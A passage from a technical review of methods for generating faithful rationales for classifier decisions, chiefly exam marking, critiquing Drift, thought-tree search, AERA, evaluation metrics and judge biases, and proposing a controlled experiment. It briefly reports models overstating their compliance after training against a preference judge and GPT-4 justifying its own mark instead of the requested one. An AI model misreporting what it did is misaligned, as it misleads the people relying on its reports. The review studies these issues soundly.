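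The posterior also may not explain the sampled model's own labels. If the model wrote a rationale before its label, the program already has that rationale and doesn't need to search for another. If the model gave the label directly, the posterior describes a different kind of run, in which the model reasons first. The posterior is most informative about the model's general habits, such as which arguments it usually writes before giving a mark of 3.

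### Drift, step by step

Li, Yan and He (2025), in *Drift*, applied search to rationales for classification. (Li and He also worked on AERA and the thought trees.) Drift combines three models. A classifier fine-tuned for the task supplies the label. A general language model, the backbone, writes the text. An expert, which is a language model trained on a related subject, scores what the backbone writes. For an exam answer, the procedure is:

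1. The classifier reads the answer and outputs a mark.
2. At the first position of the output, the program removes every other mark from the backbone's vocabulary and rescales the remaining probabilities.
3. The backbone continues the text, with three possible continuations for each candidate and at most ten candidates at a time.
4. After each new token, the expert gives every candidate a score, α.
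5. When the texts are complete, the program outputs the one with the highest average α.

The second step doesn't guarantee the classifier's label. Suppose the classifier predicts 2, and the backbone's probabilities for the first token are 0.5 for "3", 0.2 for "2", 0.15 for the other marks together and 0.15 for tokens that aren't marks. After the program removes every mark except "2", the probability of "2" is 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that the backbone starts with a token that isn't a mark.

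Li, Yan and He describe the method as sequential Monte Carlo, but their published algorithm has no resampling step. It is closer to beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations, with the expert choosing the winner. It also averages the scores, whereas sequential Monte Carlo would multiply them. If the scores are probabilities, this can change the winner. Four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a higher average than four tokens at 0.6 (0.68 compared with 0.60), but a much lower product (0.007 compared with 0.13). Averaging can therefore select a rationale with one very implausible word, which might be a "not" that reverses its meaning.

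More important for faithfulness, a separate classifier produces the label before Drift writes the rationale. The backbone receives only the label from the classifier, and the expert has no access to the classifier's internal workings either. Drift is conditioned generation with an added search, so the independence argument applies fully. If classifiers A and B both output 2, Drift would write the same rationale for both.

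### Drift's results

The tests used 100 examples from each of seven datasets. Four contain science and biology exam questions, two cover language inference (SNLI and MNLI), and one is a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows averages with Llama 3 8B as the backbone. The "faithfulness" scores are Li, Yan and He's own.

| | Exam questions | Language inference | TruthfulQA | All seven datasets |
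|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: classifier | 84% | 87% | 100% | 87% |
| Accuracy: backbone alone | 35% | 53% | 47% | 42% |
| Accuracy: expert alone | 66% | 76% | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy: Drift | 75% | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| Faithfulness: backbone alone | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Faithfulness: expert alone | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.240 | 0.112 |
| Faithfulness: Drift | 0.066 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.112 |

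Drift was far more accurate than the backbone, but it had the answers of a much better classifier to work from. More surprisingly, it was 13 points less accurate than that classifier. On one exam question, the classifier was right 85% of the time and Drift 57%, so at least 28 of the 100 outputs must have lacked the classifier's mark. Many of these may have had no properly formatted label at all, which counted as wrong and left the rationale without the label it was supposed to explain.

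Drift and the expert alone had the same average faithfulness, but Drift did better on language inference and worse on the other two tasks. The average isn't very informative because it mixes two measures. The samples are also small. On SNLI, the backbone scored 0.11 and Drift 0.15, a difference of four examples. With Mistral 7B as the backbone, Drift improved both accuracy and faithfulness on all seven datasets, though some of the gains were tiny (from 0.14 to 0.15 on SNLI).

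Li, Yan and He also tried each half of the system separately. With only the expert's scores, accuracy mostly rose and faithfulness rose on every task. With only the classifier's label, accuracy rose on the exam questions but fell below the backbone's on the other tasks. They attribute the drop to labels such as "contradiction", which take several tokens to write and are therefore hard to force at a single position. The full system scored best on both accuracy and faithfulness. It took 116 minutes on one exam question, compared with 88 for ordinary beam search.

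#### A weaker expert

The expert for the exam questions was a Llama model from the thought-tree project, trained on rationales that GPT-4 had written for exam answers. In another test, the expert was instead a Mistral model trained on general science questions, with no marked exam answers in its training data.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 35% | 0.032 |
| Drift with the science expert | 59% | 0.096 |
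| Drift with the marking expert | 75% | 0.066 |

Li, Yan and He present this as evidence that Drift works without a specialised expert. The accuracy results support that claim, but the expert with no knowledge of marking got the higher faithfulness score on all four questions. It may have made the rationales more responsive to the student's answer, but it is equally possible that a high score reflects something other than a good explanation of the mark.

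#### The logit-fusion baseline

Logit fusion is a simpler alternative that mixes the backbone's and the expert's probabilities for every token, without any search. Its accuracy on the exam questions was only 31%, and its faithfulness score was 0.026. Li, Yan and He conclude that looking ahead is better than adjusting one token at a time.

According to a footnote, logit fusion produced no response on more than half the samples, which makes this comparison much less useful. If those samples counted as wrong, as the scoring rules imply, more than 62% of the responses it did produce were right. Most of the baseline's failures were missing responses, so its score is weak evidence of how faithful a working version would have been.

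*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that mixing models token by token works badly. The researchers looked for endings that suited both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", using GPT-2. Multiplying the two probabilities at each token favoured bland endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 endings with a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-ending method and 0.090 for the token-by-token method, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports the general case for looking beyond the next token, although Drift's baseline averaged probabilities rather than multiplying them.

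### What Drift's scores measure

For exam answers, the test removes the clause w from the student's answer and has the system write a new rationale. The score is

Sim(w, old rationale) − Sim(w, new rationale)

where Sim is a measure of similar meaning. If the removed clause is "roots take up water", the old rationale should resemble it and the new one shouldn't. The scores were small. Drift's average of 0.066 means that the similarity fell by less than 0.07.

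Li, Yan and He say in the main text that they choose the clause most similar to the old rationale, but in the appendix they say they choose the one most similar to the key elements. The first choice would inflate the score, because a clause picked for its similarity to the old rationale will usually be less similar to a new rationale that is worded differently, even if the rewording has nothing to do with the deletion.

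For the other datasets, the test inserts or replaces a word and counts how often the new rationale contains it. Unlike Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test, it also counts mentions of words that didn't affect the label. In one published example, the first sentence is "frugally Requires free registration" and the second is "Does not require free registration." Drift outputs "contradiction" and a rationale stating that the website "[frugally] requires free registration". The test counts this as a success, even though the sentences contradict each other because of "not" and would do so without "frugally".

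As with the original insertion test, a system could score very well by copying its input. This includes exam answers, because a copied answer contains the clause before the deletion and lacks it afterwards. Copying may have contributed to Drift's scores, since the single-word overlap between rationale and prompt on the exam task rose from 0.106 for the backbone to 0.452 for Drift. Li, Yan and He, who measured this overlap, count the increase as further evidence of faithfulness.

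A rationale that stays the same when the student's answer loses a key element is a bad rationale, and these tests show that Drift's rationales change more than the backbone's when this happens. That is a form of grounding, and the paper says it focuses on models that fail to use important context. But none of the tests checks why the classifier chose its label. If somebody deletes the sentence about roots and water from the plant answer, B lowers the mark because the answer is shorter. Drift's new rationale would no longer mention water, and it would get a good score for a change unrelated to B's reason for lowering the mark.

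### One language model choosing another's words

The blog post *An explanation for every token* describes a different use of two models. A base model, text-davinci-003, proposes its five most likely next tokens. GPT-4 then explains which one is best and selects it. This repeats until the text is finished, so every token has its own explanation.

When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the base model gave "The" a probability of 99.4% and "Paris" 0.4%. GPT-4 argued that an assistant wouldn't begin its answer with "The", and chose "Paris". This is a poor reason, since an assistant might well begin with "The capital of France is". The author found the explanations often badly reasoned but faithful, because GPT-4 never argued for one token and then selected another. As with other reasoning that comes before an answer, this shows that the explanation and the choice are consistent, but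 GPT-4 could still have settled on "Paris" before writing its argument.

The explanation is about GPT-4's choice and doesn't explain why the base model strongly preferred "The". If the base model were a classifier that gave 3 points a probability of 0.9, and GPT-4 selected 2 points with a sensible reason, the user would get GPT-4's mark and a reason for it instead of an explanation of the classifier's mark. The method was also between 100 and 1,000 times slower than ordinary generation, and the text was often worse than either model could write alone.

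### Newer rewards

A search is only as good as the score that guides it, and much of the recent work is on better scores. Some of these scores again measure grounding. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for reasoning steps that the required evidence supports, and penalises unsupported steps more heavily when the answer is wrong. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning is consistent and supported by its citations. In that paper, "faithfulness" explicitly means a property of the written text, not a claim about the model's underlying computation.

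Using more computation without a better score doesn't seem to help much. Mayne and colleagues varied how long two models reasoned and tested how well the models' explanations helped predict their behaviour. Longer reasoning helped slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a model criticise and rewrite its own explanation. It measures the results with Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test, which avoids the "frugally" problem but doesn't penalise irrelevant mentions.

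In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word into the input and check whether the model's own label changes. The explanation scores 1 if it mentions a word that changed the label or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Copying the whole input scores only 0.5 on average, the same as never mentioning the inserted word, because the word changed the label in half of the training examples. They used this score as a training reward, but a program could in principle use the same kind of check to choose between candidate rationales.

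After training, phi-CCT for inserted random words rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. These scores aren't comparable with phi-CCT scores from ordinary data, in which very few insertions change the label. For inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two figures for an experiment in which the models only had to say whether the hint had affected them, so one pair may be a copying error.

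In that yes-or-no experiment, models that had learned to predict which words changed their labels still failed to mention those words in their explanations, and often wrote that the word had no effect. Detecting an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills. Llama's training on random words also carried over slightly to hints (0.178), but Qwen's didn't.

Cheah and colleagues recorded which words mattered before training and never updated the record. This is a weakness because training may have changed the model's decisions as well as its explanations, and they didn't measure by how much. Like the insertion test, the reward also checks only whether the explanation names the word, not whether it describes the word's role correctly.

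## Baselines, and conditioned generation compared with search

Each baseline is a comparison that tests a different reason why a score might be high. For example, suppose teachers accept 85% of the rationales a system writes for exam marks. If they would also accept 70% of its rationales for wrong marks, only 15 of those 85 percentage points depend on whether the student's answer deserves the mark.

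| Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model trained on labels alone | How much accuracy the rationales cost |
| A rationale for a wrong label | Whether the writing convinces people without evidence |
| A rationale written without the label | Whether giving the writer the label changes anything |
| A random, shuffled or blank rationale | Whether the content matters, or only the format and length |
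| The best of n complete rationales, for the same computation | Whether a search does better than simply trying more often |

The label-only baseline should use the same model as the rationale writer, because a stronger writer can hide any performance lost by adding rationales. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) uses the same 3-billion-parameter model for both. The model scored 0.868 after training on 8,000 labels, while the best version that also learned from rationales scored 0.767. But that version had only 2,400 labels, so the rationales may not account for the whole gap.

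*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examined cases where training on rationales made models less accurate. Replacing each rationale with an equally long run of meaningless placeholders returned performance to the level of label-only training, so the harm came from the rationales' content. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, cite a 2024 finding by Wadhwa and colleagues that the benefit of training on another model's reasoning can persist even when the reasoning is shuffled. In such cases, a gain in accuracy is not evidence that the reasoning was good.

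The wrong-label baseline uses rationales generated for an incorrect label. For example, a request for reasons to give the plant answer 3 points might produce "It covers all three, because air contains carbon dioxide." Conditioned generation and thought trees can both easily produce such rationales, but neither AERA's evaluation nor the thought tree's includes this baseline.

The best-of-n baseline matters most for search, because search always takes more computation than writing one rationale. For a question with three key elements, a thought tree needs 30 to 70 yes-or-no replies, plus a short reason for each branch. A fair comparison lets the same model use that much computation to write complete rationales, then uses a vote or a scorer to choose among them.

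### Thought trees on six exam questions

Li and colleagues compared their thought trees with two baselines, AERA and a label-only DeBERTa classifier (an encoder similar to BERT). They used the four public questions from the AERA study and two private biology questions from an exam service. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the examiners.

| Question | DeBERTa | AERA | Tree alone | Mixtral, fine-tuned | Mixtral, after preference training |
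|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private 1 | 0.885 | 0.714 | 0.789 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Private 2 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.671 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| Vinegar experiment | 0.853 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Stretching plastics | 0.819 | 0.542 | 0.786 | 0.689 | 0.779 |
| Protein synthesis | 0.819 | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.845 |
| Cell membranes | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.583 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Mean | 0.843 | 0.597 | 0.726 | 0.783 | 0.825 |

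The finished Mixtral model comes within 0.02 of the DeBERTa classifier on average and beats it on two questions, which is a good result for a system that also writes reasons. But this doesn't show that writing reasons barely reduces performance, because Mixtral is far larger than DeBERTa and Li and colleagues didn't train Mixtral on the marks alone. A Mixtral model trained that way might have beaten both.

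The tree's own score is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 had only a few worked examples in its prompt, while the classifier, AERA and Mixtral were all trained on hundreds or thousands.

### The 38% gain over AERA

Li and colleagues report that the trained model improves on AERA by 38%, which is 0.825 divided by 0.597. More than half of that gain comes from Private 2, where AERA's kappa was almost zero. These are the means with and without that question, calculated from the published scores:

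| | All six questions | Gain over AERA | Without Private 2 | Gain over AERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | 0.597 | – | 0.716 | – |
| Tree alone | 0.726 | 22% | 0.737 | 3% |
| Trained Mixtral | 0.825 | 38% | 0.833 | 16% |

AERA seems to have given nearly every answer to Private 2 the same mark. It was right on 25.5% of the 196 test answers, and its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four possible marks, was 0.102. A program that always output one mark and was right 25.5% of the time would also have a macro F1 of 0.102, because its F1 would be 0.41 for that mark and 0 for the other three.

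Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of data, since Private 2 had only 358 training answers. They may be right, but AERA reached 0.714 on Private 1 with 440. The failure belongs in the comparison if small datasets regularly break AERA, but not if it came from one bad training run, and we can't tell which from a single question.

Even the 16% doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. They use different teacher models (ChatGPT and GPT-4) and different final models (LongT5 and the much larger Mixtral). The new system also had preference training, which alone raised its mean from 0.783 to 0.825.

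Other results in the paper suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. When Mixtral replaced GPT-4 in building the trees, the mean kappa fell to 0.598, level with AERA. With Private 2 excluded, the mean was 0.595, well below AERA's 0.716. A Mixtral model trained only on the four public questions still scored 0.612 on Private 2, while AERA, which was trained on that question, scored 0.002. The size of the final model seems to matter less if the model is recent. Llama 3 8B, trained on the same tree rationales, reached 0.808.

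Li and colleagues considered upgrading AERA to GPT-4. They decided against it because GPT-4 sometimes justified a mark of its own instead of the examiner's mark in the prompt, as in "0 points; 2.5 points". This happened in 5 of the 89 cases they checked, and never with ChatGPT. It is a fairly small obstacle, since a program could detect the second mark and rerun the prompt.

Two further controls would have helped. In the first, GPT-4 would mark each answer directly, without a tree. On the four public questions, ChatGPT had a kappa of 0.644 when it marked directly, compared with 0.724 for GPT-4's trees, and the difference could come from the tree or from the better model. In the second, GPT-4 would write several complete rationales for each answer, and Li and colleagues would pair those that reached the correct mark with those that didn't. Training Mixtral on these preference pairs would show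 whether the tree adds anything beyond repeated sampling.

### Two ways of using the examiner's mark

Conditioned generation and search also differ less than their names suggest, because both systems use the examiner's mark to make their training data. AERA's repair step puts the mark in the prompt, while the thought-tree method uses it to select paths. This selection is a form of rejection sampling, so the chosen rationales also depend on the mark.

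One advantage of filtering is that the mark can't change a rationale's content. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rely on this. They train a judge of chatbot responses on a stronger model's reasoning and use human preferences only afterwards, to discard cases where the stronger model disagreed with them. They kept 73% of 41,388 cases. They argue that this reasoning records how the model reached a judgement, whereas reasoning written already knowing the answer justifies that answer.

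*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a model can also rationalise an answer it chose itself, and the filter keeps the rationale whenever that answer is correct.

#### A comparison on matched texts

*RexDrug* (2026) comes close to a fair test of label-blind against label-conditioned generation. The task is to find which drugs a medical text reports as used in combination. In the label-blind version, GPT-4o wrote four lines of reasoning for each of 1,362 texts without seeing the correct answer, and a program kept those that reached it, which left usable reasoning for 802 texts. In the label-conditioned version, GPT-4o had the answer while writing and a second model reviewed the result, which left usable reasoning for 1,098 texts.

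Qwen2.5-7B models trained on label-conditioned reasoning scored 3.0 to 4.4 points higher on the study's four measures than those trained on label-blind reasoning. But when both were trained on the same 658 texts, the label-blind models scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on three measures and 1.3 points lower on the fourth. Conditioning on the label therefore seems to have helped mainly by producing more training examples.

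The match isn't perfect, because only the label-conditioned reasoning was reviewed. The 658 texts are also ones GPT-4o could solve on its own, where having the answer in the prompt is least likely to make much difference. The study measured accuracy, not faithfulness.

AERA's experiments support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues got much better results with the full repair stage than by discarding the mis-marked answers, but mostly because discarding left too little training data for the plastics question. On the other three questions, the mean kappa was 0.774 with the repair stage and 0.737 without it.

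#### When the label changes the rationale

For easy cases, the label in the prompt may hardly affect the rationale. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared rationales written with and without the correct label, in a task about how persuasive images are. Two measures of semantic similarity were both about 92%. The comparison covered only cases where the model chose the correct label without being given it, whereas AERA uses conditioned generation for cases where ChatGPT got the mark wrong. A high similarity score can also hide an important difference. For example, "It covers water and light" and "It covers water and air" are similar sentences that credit the student with different things.

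When a model is given the answer, its reasoning can also show signs of this. In the *RexDrug* study, label-conditioned generation produced no usable reasoning for 264 texts. For 223 of them, the main fault was that the reasoning referred to the supplied answer or argued backwards from it, although the instructions prohibited this.

Singh and colleagues show that a model can learn to repeat such traces if they stay in its training data. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for 18,388 medical cases with the correct diagnosis in its prompt, and often included a phrase like "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy". A smaller model trained on this text used such a phrase in 33.9% of new cases, although it wasn't given the diagnosis. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases.

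Deleting the phrase from the training data raised the small model's accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The rest of the reasoning, written by a model that had been given the diagnosis, was unchanged.

#### The classifier that nobody explained

DeBERTa is only an accuracy baseline in these experiments. Neither AERA nor the trained Mixtral model receives DeBERTa's marks, so their rationales can't be about its decisions and may support different marks. DeBERTa was right on 75.2% of answers on average and Mixtral on 72.8%, which guarantees only that both were right on at least 48%. On the other answers, a school that took marks from DeBERTa and rationales from Mixtral might give a student 2 points with a rationale for 3.

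### Human ratings of 30 cases

Li and colleagues recruited people online to rate rationales for 30 answers sampled from the six questions. The table shows how many rationales passed.

| Criterion | Trained Mixtral | AERA |
|---|---|---|
| Key elements matched correctly | 25 | 11 |
| Rubric applied faithfully | 29 | 20 |
| Mark correct | 25 | 15 |

"Faithfully" here means faithfully to the marking rubric, as it did in AERA's own evaluation, so these figures measure grounding and accuracy. The gap on key elements is too large to be chance. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 66–93% for Mixtral and 22–54% for AERA.

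The sample somewhat favors Mixtral, whose marks were right for 83% of the sampled answers, compared with 73% over the full test sets. AERA's marks were right for 50% of the sampled answers, compared with 58% over the full test sets.

AERA's ratings are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which 83% of its rationales matched the key elements correctly, compared with only 37% here. The two private questions were new, and AERA may sometimes have failed to produce a sensible rationale on Private 2, where Li and colleagues found that some of its outputs just repeated template phrases. But even if 10 of the 30 answers came from the private questions and AERA failed on all of them, its earlier rate on the other 20 would still give about 55% overall. Stricter raters here or overly lenient raters in the earlier study could explain the rest of the drop.

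### GPT-4's preferences

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 pairs of rationales and asked which was more accurate and helpful, using 30 answers from each question.

| Comparison | Wins for the first system |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mixtral against AERA | 99.17% |
| Mixtral after preference training against AERA | 100% |
| Mixtral after preference training against fine-tuned Mixtral | 100% |

They warn that the last result doesn't necessarily mean that preference training made the rationales better. In some pairs the two rationales were identical, and GPT-4 wrote that "Neither is more accurate or helpful than the other" before choosing one, as the prompt required.

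This caveat should also make us doubt the comparisons with AERA. The published prompt always lists the baseline as rationale A and the new system as rationale B, including when AERA is the baseline. If B won every time even though some pairs were identical, GPT-4 sometimes chose B without reason. Repeating each comparison with the order reversed would have shown how much of the result was due to position.

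The cell membrane question also suggests that something besides accuracy decided these comparisons. AERA's marks on it were slightly more accurate than the trained Mixtral's (89.4% compared with 87.2%). The prompt showed GPT-4 the examiner's mark, so AERA should have won at least a few pairs, but it won none. GPT-4 may have preferred Mixtral's longer rationales, or their style, which Mixtral had learned from GPT-4's own rationales.

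### What preferences track

People's preferences between rationales do contain information about quality. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied which attributes of a rationale best predict these preferences. They took 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' responses, and 80 from a smaller benchmark. Three language models scored the responses on 12 attributes, and the three lead authors did the same for a sample. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these scores.

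They listed the five most influential attributes for each combination of dataset and score source, making eight lists. Correctness appears in all eight, completeness in seven, plausibility in five (including all four for Chatbot Arena), and faithfulness in one.

Their definition of faithfulness also includes support from "the provided evidence", so even that one appearance may reflect grounding in that evidence. Preferences are therefore a reasonable way to find correct and complete rationales, at least for maths and logic, but not faithful ones.

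*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* shows the judge an essay, its score and two rationales, and asks which rationale "most accurately explains" the quality of the essay. This wording doesn't fix the problem, because a judge could answer perfectly without knowing anything about how a model arrived at the score.

Explanations can even become less faithful as they get closer to what people prefer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. Including a rationale in the prompt to guide them made the edits smaller and closer to the words that people consider important, but less faithful to the models' decisions. This conflict isn't inevitable, because larger models' explanations were both more faithful and closer to human rationales.

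Training a rationale generator against a judge also risks teaching it to write "according to the marking rubric" more often without applying the rubric any better. Liu and Wang trained chatbots to satisfy various judges. Training against the rival judge that best predicted people's preferences produced a chatbot that wrote that it had followed its instructions but followed them less well than before training. They also found that one round of reinforcement learning made their own rubrics better at predicting preferences but less like the rubrics that experts write.

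### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of search, an experiment has to hold the model, the source of the labels, the computation and the test of faithfulness constant. Parts of such a design already exist. *RexDrug* trains the same model on the same texts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* collects two types of explanation from the same set of models and tests both in the same way, though neither type involves search. For exam marking, the whole design could look like this:

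1. Build two classifiers whose reasons are known, one that counts key elements and one that counts words, like A and B. Choose answers to which both give the same mark.
2. Have one language model write all the rationales. It always receives the answer, the rubric and the classifier's mark, but never the examiner's mark, because the classifier is what needs explaining.
3. Compare four methods: one rationale with the mark in the prompt, the best of n such rationales, the best of n written without the mark and then filtered by it, and a thought tree with its paths filtered by the mark.
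4. Apart from the single rationale, give every method the same computation per answer, counting the text the model reads as well as the text it writes.
5. Test every rationale on edited answers, for example with the sentence about water replaced by an equally long one about football.
6. Include a rationale for a wrong mark, one borrowed from another answer, and a blank one.

The simulatability gain that Mayne and colleagues use is a good choice for the fifth step. The predicting models get the original answer and its mark with or without the rationale, so a rationale can't raise the gain by repeating the mark. The scorer that picks the best of n must be different from this test, or the search will just find rationales that suit the test.

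The independence argument implies that each of the four methods will write the same rationales for A as for B. If those rationales are about water and light, they will help people predict A and mislead them about B. A better search might well make the rationales more persuasive, which would increase both effects. The results for A and B should therefore be reported separately, because an average could hide the difference.

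A more interesting version adds the classifier's marks for a few edited answers. Conditioned generation would receive these marks in the prompt. A search would use them to score candidates and keep the rationale that best predicts them. The final test would use different edits. There would be four groups, with and without this evidence and with and without search. I expect the evidence to matter more than the search, but the experiments described here do not settle this for faithfulness to a separate classifier.

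The experiment would also need far more than 30 answers. If two methods differ in success by 5 percentage points and give different outcomes on a fifth of the answers, the experiment needs about 625 answers to detect the difference four times out of five. To compare training data instead, the same student model should learn from the same answers under each method, as in the *RexDrug* comparison. The experiment could also include a condition based on *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which samples several chains of thought for each input and pairs the most faithful with the least faithful, according to an automatic test, as preference data. Li and colleagues pair rationales by whether the mark is correct, so training one model on each kind of pair would show whether rewarding correct marks also makes rationales more faithful.
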